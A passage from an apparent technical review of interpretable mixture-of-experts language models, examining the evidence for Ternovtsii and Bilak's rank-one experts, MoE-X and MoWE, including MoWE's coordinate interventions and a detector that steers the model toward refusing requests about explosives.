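The experts' roles are only weakly reproducible. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained the same design from two random starts, listed the 20 words that each expert promotes most, and looked for the most similar list in the other model. The best matches shared about five words, an overlap of 0.13 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. They call this 500 times the random level, but that level, 0.0003, is the average overlap between two random lists. The best match among 1,024 random lists would typically share one word, an overlap of 0.026.

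### Four lines of evidence for meaningful experts

Despite this, Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that individual experts have distinct meanings. First, they multiplied each expert's output vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into word scores, to find which words the expert promotes. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and one in the sixth layer promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". They inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and judged 15 percent of the experts to be clearly monosemantic and 65 percent moderately polysemantic. Another 12 percent promote very common words or leftover formatting symbols, and 8 percent appear to turn one kind of word into another, such as verb stems into endings.

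The second line of evidence is how the router handles function words such as "the" and "or". These are also the most frequent words, so a router that separates them from other words might be responding only to frequency. To rule this out, Ternovtsii and Bilak added a group of equally common content words, such as "time" and "city". Grammatical class explained the routing better than frequency did in all eight layers, and its advantage grew with depth. This shows that routing follows broad word classes, which is a much weaker property than each expert holding one concept.

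The interventions, the third line of evidence, are the most direct test of what the experts hold. To steer the model, Ternovtsii and Bilak added the target expert's centroid to the token's position and rescaled the sum to length 1. Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts. For place names, the median increase was 56 percent over 39 prompts. The probability rose by about 20 percent for military and legal words and by 3 percent for social words.

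Steering boosts the target expert and also replaces most of what the layer would otherwise have done. Suppose the target's centroid is at right angles to the token's position, and the expert with the highest score has a cosine of 0.6 with the token and 0 with the target. Before steering, the target scores 0 and the other expert scores 18. Afterwards, they score 21.2 and 12.7, and the softmax gives the target several thousand times the weight of the expert that had scored highest. This explains why two targets in the same layer interfere. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards time and place together in one layer, the effect on time words fell from 567 to 41 percent, whereas time and number experts in different layers kept almost their full effects.

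Blocking an expert is a cleaner test, and it worked for two of the four categories. Without the chosen expert, the probability of time words fell by 34 percent and that of place names by 23 percent. The probability of number words did not change, and that of connectives such as "moreover" fell by only 0.4 percent, because the router rarely selected those two experts on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because at most 12 of the 1,024 experts run at a time, so a random one is almost never in use. Blocking a different expert that the router did select would be a more informative control.

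Ternovtsii and Bilak also replaced the output vector of the expert for place names. This lowered the probability of place names by 46 percent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. The result confirms that the expert matters for place names, but it partly follows from how they chose the expert. They label an expert by the words its output vector promotes, so boosting or removing that vector should change the probability of those words, although later layers can alter the effect. The test provides little evidence about whether the expert is active for one kind of input or several.

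They also found comparable steering effects in a model with a standard linear router. They claim cosine routing's advantage is that a reader can find related experts by comparing centroids, without first running test prompts through the model.

### Whether one output direction makes an expert monosemantic

Ternovtsii and Bilak describe rank-one experts as "monosemantic by construction". This construction guarantees only that an expert's output is a multiple of v. An ordinary ReLU neuron in a dense layer also has one input vector and one output vector, yet is often polysemantic. If French text and legal language both have a positive dot product with u, the expert can be active for both. The output vector v can also promote unrelated words, since it has 1,024 entries and overlaps with the directions of many words.

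Routing could narrow an expert's inputs, because the expert runs only on tokens near its centroid. But that would depend on what the router learns, and the experiments with untrained routers suggest that the prediction objective alone does little to shape this. Ternovtsii and Bilak themselves count more than four moderately polysemantic experts for every clearly monosemantic one.

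## Treating the whole layer as one wide, sparse network

Ternovtsii and Bilak's experts have one neuron each instead of the usual thousands. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X keeps experts of ordinary size but treats all their neurons as one very wide layer.

### Joining the experts into one layer

Expert i computes its activations aᵢ = σ(Uᵢx), and its output matrix Vᵢ turns them into the output Eᵢ(x) = Vᵢaᵢ. Because the routing weight gᵢ is a single number, it makes no difference whether it multiplies the output or the activations:

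y = Σ gᵢVᵢaᵢ = Σ Vᵢ(gᵢaᵢ).

Now put the N output matrices side by side, and join the N weighted activation vectors end to end:

V = [V₁ V₂ … V_N], and a = (g₁a₁, g₂a₂, …, g_Na_N).

The layer's output is then y = Va, the formula for a single feed-forward layer with N × m neurons.

The toy layer from the first section had four experts with two neurons each and routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for experts 1 and 3. Expert 1 had the activations 3 and 0. Let expert 3 have the activations 1 and 4, which write along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The joined vector is

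a = (2.19, 0, 0, 0, 0.27, 1.08, 0, 0),

and adding up the three active neurons gives (2.46, 1.08), as before.

In their chess models, Yang and colleagues use eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and select two per token. The joined layer is 16,384 neurons wide, and at most 4,096 entries of a are non-zero. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns negative sums into small negative numbers instead of zero, about 4,091 entries are non-zero. MoE-X uses ReLU and a new router, which together reduce this to about 166, or 1 percent of the width. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a GELU neuron with an activation of −0.01 counts as active although it adds almost nothing to the output.

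The same rewriting works for any mixture of experts, so it isn't evidence that a particular one is interpretable. But it lets researchers score a mixture's neurons the same way as a dense layer's. It also shows how little routing contributes to sparsity here. The router can choose only 28 pairs from eight experts, and it switches all 2,048 neurons in an expert on or off together. Any finer selection has to happen inside the experts, which is why Yang and colleagues changed the activation function as well as the router.

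### Chess positions as known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary text, so it is hard to check how many a model's neurons capture. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by studying models that predict the moves of board games. Their chess model learned from 16 million human games, written as lists of moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The lists contain no board positions, but 99.8 percent of the moves the model predicts are legal. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations, recovers almost the whole position. The model therefore represents the board, and each fact about the board is a feature researchers can look for.

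Karvonen and colleagues defined 768 board-state properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. "White knight on f3" is an example. They count a unit as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and then ask how well it detects each property. Precision is the share of positions with the unit on that have the property. Recall is the share of positions with the property in which the unit is on. The F1 score combines the two:

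F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Coverage is the F1 score of the best single unit for each property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the board. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues found the properties that each unit detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a property whenever any unit that met this threshold for it was on, and calculated the F1 score of the predicted board.

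The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions, and one neuron is on in 100 of these and in no others. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. If three more neurons each do the same for a different 100 of the remaining 300 positions, the four together recover the property perfectly, but its coverage is still 0.4. Neurons that are reliable when active can therefore produce a high reconstruction score even if each responds to only part of a concept.

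Karvonen and colleagues designed the scores to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The best autoencoders reached 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, while linear probes reached 0.98 for both. Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights reached only 0.11 and 0.01, so the method alone doesn't produce high scores.

Neither score directly measures how many neurons are monosemantic. Coverage depends on at most 768 neurons, one per property, so the other 15,000 or so in MoE-X could all be polysemantic without lowering it. A wider layer also has more candidate neurons for each property, which can raise the best F1 score even if the typical neuron is no more monosemantic. A neuron that responds only to pinned pieces adds nothing to either score, because pins are not among the 768 properties.

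### Width and sparsity in dense models

Before building MoE-X, Yang and colleagues tested how width and sparsity affect coverage in dense eight-layer chess models. They scored the sixth layer, where reconstruction peaks.

They widened the feed-forward layers either together with the residual stream or alone, keeping d at 512. Both raised coverage, but widening them alone raised it more for the same number of parameters. With 8,192 neurons per layer, coverage reached 0.53. This agrees with Jermyn and colleagues' finding that spare neurons made monosemantic solutions possible in toy networks.

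To vary sparsity, they replaced GELU with ReLU or kept only the largest activations in each layer. Sparser activations usually raised coverage, especially in larger models, but the sparsest models did not always score highest. They also tried adding an activation penalty to the training loss, as early sparse autoencoders do, but it barely reduced the number of active neurons and was hard to tune.

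Yang and colleagues conclude that an interpretable layer should be wide and sparse. They start from a mixture of experts, which can be wide without using all its neurons on every token, and adapt it to make the active experts sparse too.

### Choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

The first change in MoE-X is to use ReLU in the experts, so many neurons in a selected expert have an activation of exactly zero. The second is a router that gives higher scores to experts with fewer active neurons. Counting these neurons exactly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the experts' input weights.

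A neuron's weighted sum is h = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and ReLU leaves the neuron active if h is above zero. Yang and colleagues assume that the weights that an expert's m neurons give to input i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation τᵢ. If the draws for different inputs are also independent, h follows a normal distribution too, with

mean M = Σ μᵢxᵢ, and variance T² = Σ τᵢ²xᵢ².

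The probability that h is above zero is Φ(M/T), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expert should therefore have about m × Φ(M/T) active neurons. The router gives it the score

s = −erf(M / (√2 T)) = 1 − 2Φ(M/T),

which is 1 minus twice the estimated fraction of active neurons. It then keeps the k highest scores and applies a softmax, as an ordinary router does.

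In this example, the token is x = (1, 2) and there are two experts with 2,048 neurons each. Both experts have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 for the two inputs, so T² = 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.

| | Mean weights | M | M/T | Estimated active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.06 | 296 | 0.71 |
| Expert B | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 741 | 0.28 |

The router prefers expert A. If it selects both, their routing weights are 0.61 and 0.39.

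In the trained model, the routing weights must usually be much closer together, because only about 4 percent of the neurons in the selected experts are active. For example, if one expert has 2 percent active and the other 6 percent, their scores are 0.96 and 0.88 and their routing weights are 0.52 and 0.48. The router then selects which experts run but hardly affects how much each contributes.

The estimate takes little compute. With eight experts and d = 512, computing the means and standard deviations requires a pass over 8.4 million weights, but the router can reuse them for every token in a batch. Each token then needs only about 8,000 multiplications, compared with 8.4 million for running the input side of every expert.

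The router also changes the experts during training, because it computes its scores from the experts' input weights instead of having weights of its own. When training raises an expert's score for a token, it therefore adjusts those weights so that fewer of the expert's neurons respond to that token. With ReLU, about 313 neurons are active per token under an ordinary router, compared with 166 under this one.

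### When the estimate fails

The weights don't have to be exactly normally distributed, because a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal as long as a few large entries of x don't dominate it.

Independence is the more doubtful part of the assumption, because the weights of a neuron that has learned a feature depend on one another. Let x = (1, 1), and suppose half the neurons in one expert have the weights (1, 1) and the other half (−1, −1). Their sums are 2 and −2, so half the neurons (1,024) are active. In a second expert, half have the weights (1, −1) and half (−1, 1), so every sum is zero and no neuron is active. In both experts, the weights for each input have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the router gives the experts the same score.

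The estimate works well. Over 5,000 sentences, Yang and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.95 between an expert's score and how many of its neurons were active. One possible reason is that M is the dot product of x with the average input weights of the expert's neurons. Training can make an expert sparser for a kind of token by moving all its neurons away from that token's direction, a change the router can detect.

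The paper's implementation formula divides M by the variance T² instead of the standard deviation T, which can change the ranking of experts. For example, suppose one expert has M = −1.5 and T² = 2, and another has M = −0.6 and T² = 0.5. The first should win because its M/T is lower (−1.06 versus −0.85). Dividing by the variance gives −0.75 and −1.2, so the second would win instead. The high correlation suggests this is an error in the notation rather than in the code.

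Even with a perfect estimate, the expert with the fewest active neurons may not be the most useful one. An expert with no active neurons gets the highest possible score but contributes nothing to the prediction, so the usual training objective discourages this outcome. The load-balancing loss also stops the router from sending every token to the same few experts.

### The chess comparison

Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with Monet, PEER, dense models that use different activation functions, and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model based on the Switch Transformer, a widely copied early design. Like MoE-X, the Switch model selects two of eight experts.

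| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU (GPT-2) | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
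| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

All nine models predict chess moves about equally well, so greater interpretability doesn't obviously reduce performance. GEGLU, a gated version of GELU, has the lowest loss and the lowest coverage. SoLU, which was designed to make neurons more interpretable, scores below plain GELU on both measures. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence. They attribute the low scores of Monet and PEER to product keys.

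MoE-X clearly leads in reconstruction, but its 0.004 lead over Switch in coverage is too small to mean much without repeated training runs. The best single neuron for a given property is therefore no better in MoE-X than in an ordinary mixture, but more of the board can be reconstructed from neurons that are reliable when active.

The comparison matches the models only on active parameters. The dense layers have 4,096 neurons, the same number as two experts combined, while Switch and MoE-X have 16,384. Part of the mixtures' advantage may therefore come from width rather than routing. A dense model with 16,384 neurons would help separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

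The earlier width experiment makes this gap more important. In that experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, well above MoE-X's 0.428. Differences in training might explain this, since coverage keeps rising after the loss has levelled off, and the paper gives the training length as 60,000 steps in one place and 600,000 in another. The width of the dense baseline is also uncertain, because an appendix gives identical scores, 0.356 and 0.608, for a dense model in experiments it describes as using 2,048 neurons per layer. If that width is correct, the mixtures also used twice as many neurons on each token as the baseline.

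Yang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. They enlarged the dense models by widening their layers, and the mixtures by raising the number of selected experts from one to four. Scores rose with size, and MoE-X stayed ahead of other models with the same number of active parameters. But if the mixtures kept their eight experts, as the description suggests, their total width stayed the same while the fraction of experts active for each token rose from 0.125 to 0.5. Their neurons would then have become easier to interpret as routing became less sparse, whereas Herbst and colleagues found the opposite trend across full-sized models. Selecting more experts may have helped because each expert then trains on more tokens.

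### Where the improvement comes from

To separate the effects of ReLU and the new router, Yang and colleagues trained all four combinations.

| Activation | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU alone raises reconstruction by 0.095, which is 90 percent of the total gain. The new router adds 0.006 with GELU and 0.011 with ReLU. Each change slightly lowers coverage when used alone, but together they raise it by 0.004. The router increases sparsity, as Yang and colleagues intended, cutting the number of active neurons from 313 to 166. This has very little effect on either score, so the extra sparsity seems to matter little at this point.

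In the dense model, replacing GELU with ReLU lowers coverage from 0.356 to 0.312 and reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.581, although the earlier experiments found that sparser activations usually raise coverage. ReLU may only be useful in a wide layer. If a layer has too few neurons for its features, the features still have to share neurons when more of them are zeroed. The earlier experiments partly support this explanation, because sparsity helped larger models more. But the dense model and the mixture also differ in their routing and training, which could also explain the result.

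The difference in training is very important. Yang and colleagues did not train MoE-X from random weights. They used upcycling, which starts from a trained dense model and turns its feed-forward layers into experts. They reasoned that when the router selects two of eight experts for each token, each expert is trained on only a quarter of the tokens, so it learns less than a dense layer in the same number of steps. They separately tested the effect of starting from a trained model.

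| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from a dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

When trained from random weights, MoE-X has a lower reconstruction score than the dense model with longer training. Its coverage is only 0.021 higher, even though it has many more neurons. So the large advantage in reconstruction appears only when a mixture starts from a trained dense model. The experts may simply need more training, as Yang and colleagues think, in which case a longer run from random weights should close the gap.

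This also affects the comparison with Monet and PEER. Their experts have a different structure from an ordinary feed-forward layer, so they can't start as copies of one. If Yang and colleagues trained Monet and PEER from random weights, the fairer comparison is with the MoE-X model that started the same way. That model still scores higher than all three, but the lead in reconstruction over horizontal Monet shrinks from 0.312 to 0.129.

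As further evidence of specialization, Yang and colleagues projected the neurons' input weights onto a two-dimensional map. The neurons of four of MoE-X's eight experts formed clusters, while those in the Switch model did not. Yang and colleagues take the clusters to reflect interpretable topics. But the new router rewards an expert for moving its neurons' weights in a common direction, which could produce clusters even if the neurons share no topic.

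### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues also trained two sizes of MoE-X on ten billion tokens of web text and compared them with GPT-2 and Switch models trained on the same text. The table gives each model's perplexity on four text collections.

| Model | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.89 | 44.36 | 22.83 | 32.71 |
| Switch Small | 45.22 | 38.90 | 18.36 | 27.63 |
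| MoE-X Small | 43.80 | 42.58 | 19.42 | 28.11 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.87 | 35.70 | 17.19 | 24.31 |
| Switch Medium | 35.41 | 34.71 | 15.43 | 20.82 |
| MoE-X Medium | 35.01 | 35.16 | 14.78 | 21.34 |

MoE-X beats GPT-2 in all eight comparisons, but here even the active parameter counts differ. The small mixtures use 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 Small, and the medium mixtures use 555 million, compared with 354 million for GPT-2 Medium. Counting all eight experts, the mixtures store roughly 520 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Switch is a better baseline because it is the same size as MoE-X. Switch has lower perplexity in five of the eight comparisons, so the changes in MoE-X worsen prediction little or not at all.

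Yang and colleagues had no known features to check against, so they used automated interpretation. They picked 1,000 neurons at random from one middle layer of each model and scored them by detection. The open language model Llama 3.1 70B explained each neuron from 20 short passages, then used the explanation to predict which of 200 other passages activated it. Half of the 200 did, with equal numbers from each tenth of the neuron's activation range. MoE-X Small did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X Medium did better, though it is a much larger model.

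The published labels mostly describe the form of the text. Of 15 neurons listed for MoE-X Small, one responds to times of day, such as "evening" and "morning". Most of the others respond to spelling or punctuation, including hashtags, ellipses, repeated question marks and the apostrophes in contractions. The example sentences, such as "The box weighs 5 kg", read more like illustrations than passages from the web, so they are weak evidence of how selective the neurons are on real text.

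The listed neurons within one expert also have little in common. Expert 2 contains the neuron for times of day, one for hyphenated words and one for repeated punctuation. Expert 6 has neurons for acronyms, for brackets around numbers or letters, and for contractions. In a summary for general readers, Yang and colleagues write that MoE-X makes it easier to see which expert handles which concept. But their scores apply to neurons, not experts, and these examples suggest that one expert handles many concepts.

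Yang and colleagues presented MoE-X at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, four months after releasing the paper. No independent replication or larger version appears to have been published by October 2026. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) include MoE-X in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of models designed to be interpretable. They group it with designs that simplify the experts themselves, and warn that these designs still depend on routing and are sensitive to uneven use of the experts during training.

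## Giving each expert its own output coordinates

MoE-X makes the hidden neurons of a mixture sparse, but each neuron can still write anywhere in the residual stream. The router selects which experts run but doesn't restrict where they write, so their outputs can overlap. In the earlier example, a French feature with a true strength of 0.73 was measured as 0.89 because a legal expert wrote partly along the same direction.

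*Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) measured this overlap in a small model whose router selects two of eight experts. The squared cosine between the two experts' outputs averaged 0.57, whereas random directions in a space of that width would average about 0.002. Kim then added a training penalty meant to push the experts' weights towards right angles, but the output overlap stayed between 0.56 and 0.59, possibly because the penalty acted on the experts' input weights, while the directions an expert can write in depend on its output weights.

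Mankash and colleagues' Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) design instead fixes in advance which output coordinates each expert can write to. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) had earlier given each module its own part of the residual stream to write to, and MoWE applies a similar rule to the experts within a feed-forward layer.

### One expert, one coordinate

MoWE divides the d coordinates of the layer's update into N equal slices, one per expert. In the language models, N and d are both 768, so each expert has a single coordinate. Every expert reads the whole vector x, computes m = 8 gated neurons and combines them into one number:

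eᵢ(x) = Σₕ wᵢₕ (uᵢₕᵀx) SiLU(tᵢₕᵀx), summed over the eight neurons.

Here u and t are a neuron's two input vectors, w is its output weight, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The router selects k = 38 experts and computes their routing weights with a softmax, as usual. Coordinate i of the update is then

yᵢ = gᵢeᵢ(x) if the router selects expert i, and 0 otherwise.

Each coordinate receives output from at most one expert, so different experts' outputs are always at right angles, as their separate hidden layers already were. In the example, suppose the French expert writes only to coordinate 1 and the legal expert only to coordinate 2. The update is then (0.73, 0.27), and a later layer that reads coordinate 1 gets the correct value for French.

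The restriction has to apply to the experts' last step. Mankash and colleagues show that if an unrestricted matrix maps the experts' hidden neurons to the residual stream, the layer can compute the same function as a standard mixture.

The guarantee also holds only within a single layer. All 19 feed-forward layers write to the same 768 coordinates, and expert 1 in one layer is unrelated to expert 1 in the next. If the next layer's expert 1 responds to chess and writes 0.5, coordinate 1 of the residual stream holds 1.23, and the French and chess contributions can't be recovered from that sum. Attention layers can write to every coordinate, and later experts read all of them, so features can become mixed again. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) addresses part of this problem by having attention and feed-forward layers write to separate streams. It also restricts how attention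 heads exchange information, which raised the loss of a 29-million-parameter model by 2.5 to 8 percent, depending on how strict the restriction was.

Because of this mixing, Mankash and colleagues interpret the coordinates of each layer's update before the model adds it to the residual stream. They treat each of the 14,592 combinations of layer and coordinate (19 × 768) as a separate unit.

### A task with 32 hidden causes

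The first test used artificial data. Each example starts from one of 32 hidden causes. A cause turns on each of its 18 observation bits (out of 256) with probability 0.85 and each of its 8 target bits (out of 128) with probability 0.95. All other bits turn on with probability 0.02. The model receives the observation and predicts the target, so it has to infer the cause. Mankash and colleagues trained a dense model, a standard mixture and MoWE, all with a residual stream of 128 coordinates. The mixtures select 4 of 32 experts, and each MoWE expert writes to four coordinates.

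All three models predict the complete target correctly about 6 percent of the time. This is the best possible rate, because even a predictor given the cause could not predict the noise in the target bits (0.95⁸ × 0.98¹²⁰ = 0.059). Both routers select experts largely by cause. The mutual information between the selected experts and the cause is 2.97 nats in the standard mixture and 3.01 in MoWE, out of a maximum of 3.47.

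To find out where the models represent the causes, Mankash and colleagues correlated every coordinate with every cause, then scaled each coordinate's 32 absolute correlations to add up to 1. They call the largest share the coordinate's purity. A coordinate that correlates equally with four causes and with no others has a purity of 0.25. MoWE had purer coordinates and purer groups of four coordinates than the other two models. Setting one of these groups to zero also harmed predictions for fewer causes in MoWE than in the standard mixture.

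However, the groups of four have no special role in a standard mixture, where every expert writes to all 128 coordinates. The corresponding test would be to delete a whole expert. This might affect just as few causes, since the standard router identifies the cause almost as well as MoWE's does.

### The loss in prediction

Mankash and colleagues then trained two 19-layer language models of each kind on ten billion tokens, half scientific text and half source code. The standard mixture also has 768 experts with eight neurons each and selects 38 of them, but its experts write to the whole residual stream. The table gives the loss on held-out text for each kind of model, averaged over its two runs.

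| Model | Total parameters | Multiplications per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 |
| Standard mixture | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.220 |

MoWE's perplexity is about 3 percent lower than the dense model's, but the standard mixture's is 18 percent lower than MoWE's. Sparse routing lowers the loss by 0.232, and restricting where the experts write removes 85 percent of that gain. The standard mixture's additional parameters and computation may explain some of the gap. The restriction is also severe, because on each token MoWE can change only 38 of the 768 coordinates, and all eight neurons in an expert write to the same one. In the standard mixture, each of the 304 active neurons has its own output direction.

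Overlap between experts may even be useful. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found that experts in six open models handle inputs from largely overlapping parts of the activation space. In three of these models, adding the lower-ranked selected experts one at a time improved prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

MoWE's small advantage over the dense model depends on an unusually narrow baseline. MoWE's router uses more than half of its layer's computation, and the experts that run are tiny, so a dense layer with equal computation has only 455 neurons. That is fewer than the 768 coordinates it writes to, whereas feed-forward layers are usually several times wider than the residual stream. In a ten-layer pilot, Mankash and colleagues also trained a dense model with as many total parameters as MoWE. It used twice the computation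 per token but trained on half as many tokens, so total training computation was the same. Its best training loss was 2.83, compared with 2.96 for MoWE.

MoWE also needs long training to overtake even the narrow dense model. In one pair of 19-layer runs, the loss curves crossed after about 5.5 billion tokens. With 1,024 coordinates and experts in ten layers, MoWE's loss was still higher after three billion tokens, at 3.35 compared with 3.03. But with specially written software, MoWE processes 97.7 percent as many tokens per second as the dense model.

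### How specific the coordinates are

To measure interpretability, Mankash and colleagues scored 100 coordinates per layer, 1,900 in each model. They ran each model on 1,024 new passages and, for each coordinate, kept the token in each passage where it was most active. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna described the coordinate from the top 20 examples, then rated from 0 to 10 how well the description fitted the next 20. The average rating divided by ten is the raw score r. Applying the earlier correction for vague descriptions gives the coordinate's specificity, (r − q) / (1 − q), where q is the score with a description borrowed from another coordinate in the same layer. Specificity is 0 if the borrowed description fits equally well and 1 if the coordinate's own description fits perfectly. As a control, they applied a random rotation to the same updates and scored the new coordinates. A rotation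 preserves the information in the updates and the distances between them, so any change in specificity must come from the choice of axes.

| Model | Coordinates | Raw score r | Borrowed description q | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | original | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| | rotated | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture | original | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| | rotated | 0.633 | 0.484 | 0.289 |
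| MoWE | original | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| | rotated | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |

MoWE's coordinates are clearly the most specific, and about as specific as the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. Rotating MoWE's coordinates removes this advantage, so the advantage depends on the particular coordinates it learned. Rotation makes almost no difference in the other two models.

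The three models have nearly the same raw scores, and the standard mixture has the highest. MoWE leads only because its descriptions fit other coordinates badly. In the standard mixture, 56 percent of the top examples are code, compared with 39 percent in MoWE, so a description such as "source code" fits many of the standard mixture's coordinates. A model therefore scores higher when its coordinates differ from one another, as well as when they are coherent.

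Sparsity alone could produce part of this difference. A token that causes an unusually large update can be a top example for hundreds of coordinates in a dense layer, but for at most 38 in MoWE. Random sparsity would presumably also lower r, since a coordinate's examples would have little in common, so sparsity can't explain the whole result. Testing a MoWE model with an untrained router would show how much of the score depends on learned routing.

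The correction also misses one kind of vague description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. If evaluators look only at its strongest inputs, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because all pets are animals. Borrowing descriptions shows that "animal" is too broad only if other coordinates also respond to animals. If the comparison coordinate responds to code, then r is 1, q is 0 and "animal" gets a perfect specificity score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to bears. Catching this error requires inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

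MoWE leads the standard mixture by 0.255, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.185 to 0.333, and is ahead in 18 of 19 layers. The interval reflects only variation among layers and coordinates. Mankash and colleagues scored one trained model of each kind with a single language model as judge, so it is unclear how much the gap would change with another training run or another judge. All the models are also small.

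### Following and transferring "degrees"

In two case studies, Mankash and colleagues intervened on MoWE's coordinates. They first had GPT-5.6 Luna label all but 30 of the 14,592 coordinates, which had too few examples. They then studied the prompt "A right angle is 90", which MoWE completes with "degrees" at a probability of 0.715. They set each of the 722 active coordinates to zero in turn and recorded how this changed later coordinates and the prediction.

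From these effects they picked a path of four coordinates in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, with labels ranging from "numeric literals" to "measurements and distances". Deleting any of the first three reduced the activation of the next coordinate in the path, and deleting the last reduced the score of "degrees". Each reduction was larger than those from deleting at least 95 percent of the other active coordinates in the same layer. Deleting all four lowered the score of "degrees" before the softmax by 1.79, while deleting random groups from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15 in 95 percent of cases.

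Yet the probability of "degrees" fell only to 0.670. If no other word's score had changed, it would have fallen to about 0.30. So the deletion must have lowered the scores of competing words almost as much, which suggests that most of the effect was not specific to "degrees".

They then multiplied the seven largest positive values from the angle prompt by 1.5 and added them to the same coordinates at the end of "A rectangle has four". The probability of "sides" fell from 0.226 to 0.007, and "degrees" rose from 166th place to first. None of 500 random sets of coordinates with the same values did this. But "degrees" reached a probability of only 0.098, so the intervention suppressed the right answer more than it established the new one. They chose the prompts, the coordinates and the strength after looking at results, and acknowledge that their significance tests don't correct for this.

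### Detecting hazardous requests and steering the next word

The second case study combines a detector with a fixed intervention. The detector is a linear classifier that takes as input each coordinate's strongest response anywhere in a request. Mankash and colleagues trained it, using a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, to separate requests about making explosives from harmless requests phrased the same way, such as how to build a wooden birdhouse.

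For the intervention, they ran the model on one hazardous request followed by the start of a refusal, and stored the seven coordinate values largest in magnitude. When the detector flagged a new request, they added these values at the last token of "Assistant: I am". They counted the result as a refusal if the most likely next word was "unable", "sorry", "not" or "afraid". The table gives results for 100 hazardous and 100 harmless requests.

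| | MoWE | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates the detector uses | 15 | 28 |
| Hazardous requests detected | 99 | 86 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 8 | 1 |
| Refusal word after a hazardous request | 99 | 2 |
| Refusal word after a harmless request | 9 | 0 |

The dense model's detector also works well, so the dense model's coordinates carry much of the same information. The test requests use new sentence patterns, but all 20 hazardous and 20 harmless objects also appear in the training requests, so a detector can succeed by recognising their names.

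The steering result is even narrower, because the next word was "not" in all 99 successful cases. Six of the seven coordinates have labels related to negation, auxiliary verbs and similar function words. The intervention makes "I am not" more likely, but Mankash and colleagues did not let the model finish the sentence, so it might not have gone on to refuse. The coordinates matter, since random ones with the same values produced a refusal word for only 6.8 of 100 requests on average, and reversing the signs produced none.

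Seven coordinates are also a much larger share of the active coordinates in MoWE than in the dense model. At most 722 of MoWE's coordinates are non-zero at the last token, whereas the dense model can use all 14,592. Changing seven coordinates in the dense model had no effect at any strength tried, but a concept there may lie along a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates. Adding such a direction would make the steering comparison fairer. Neither case study included the standard mixture.

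### Whether output coordinates are a fair unit

Output coordinates are a natural unit in MoWE because each belongs to one expert. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no privileged basis in principle, so rotating it and adjusting the neighbouring weights could change how specific its coordinates are without changing any prediction.

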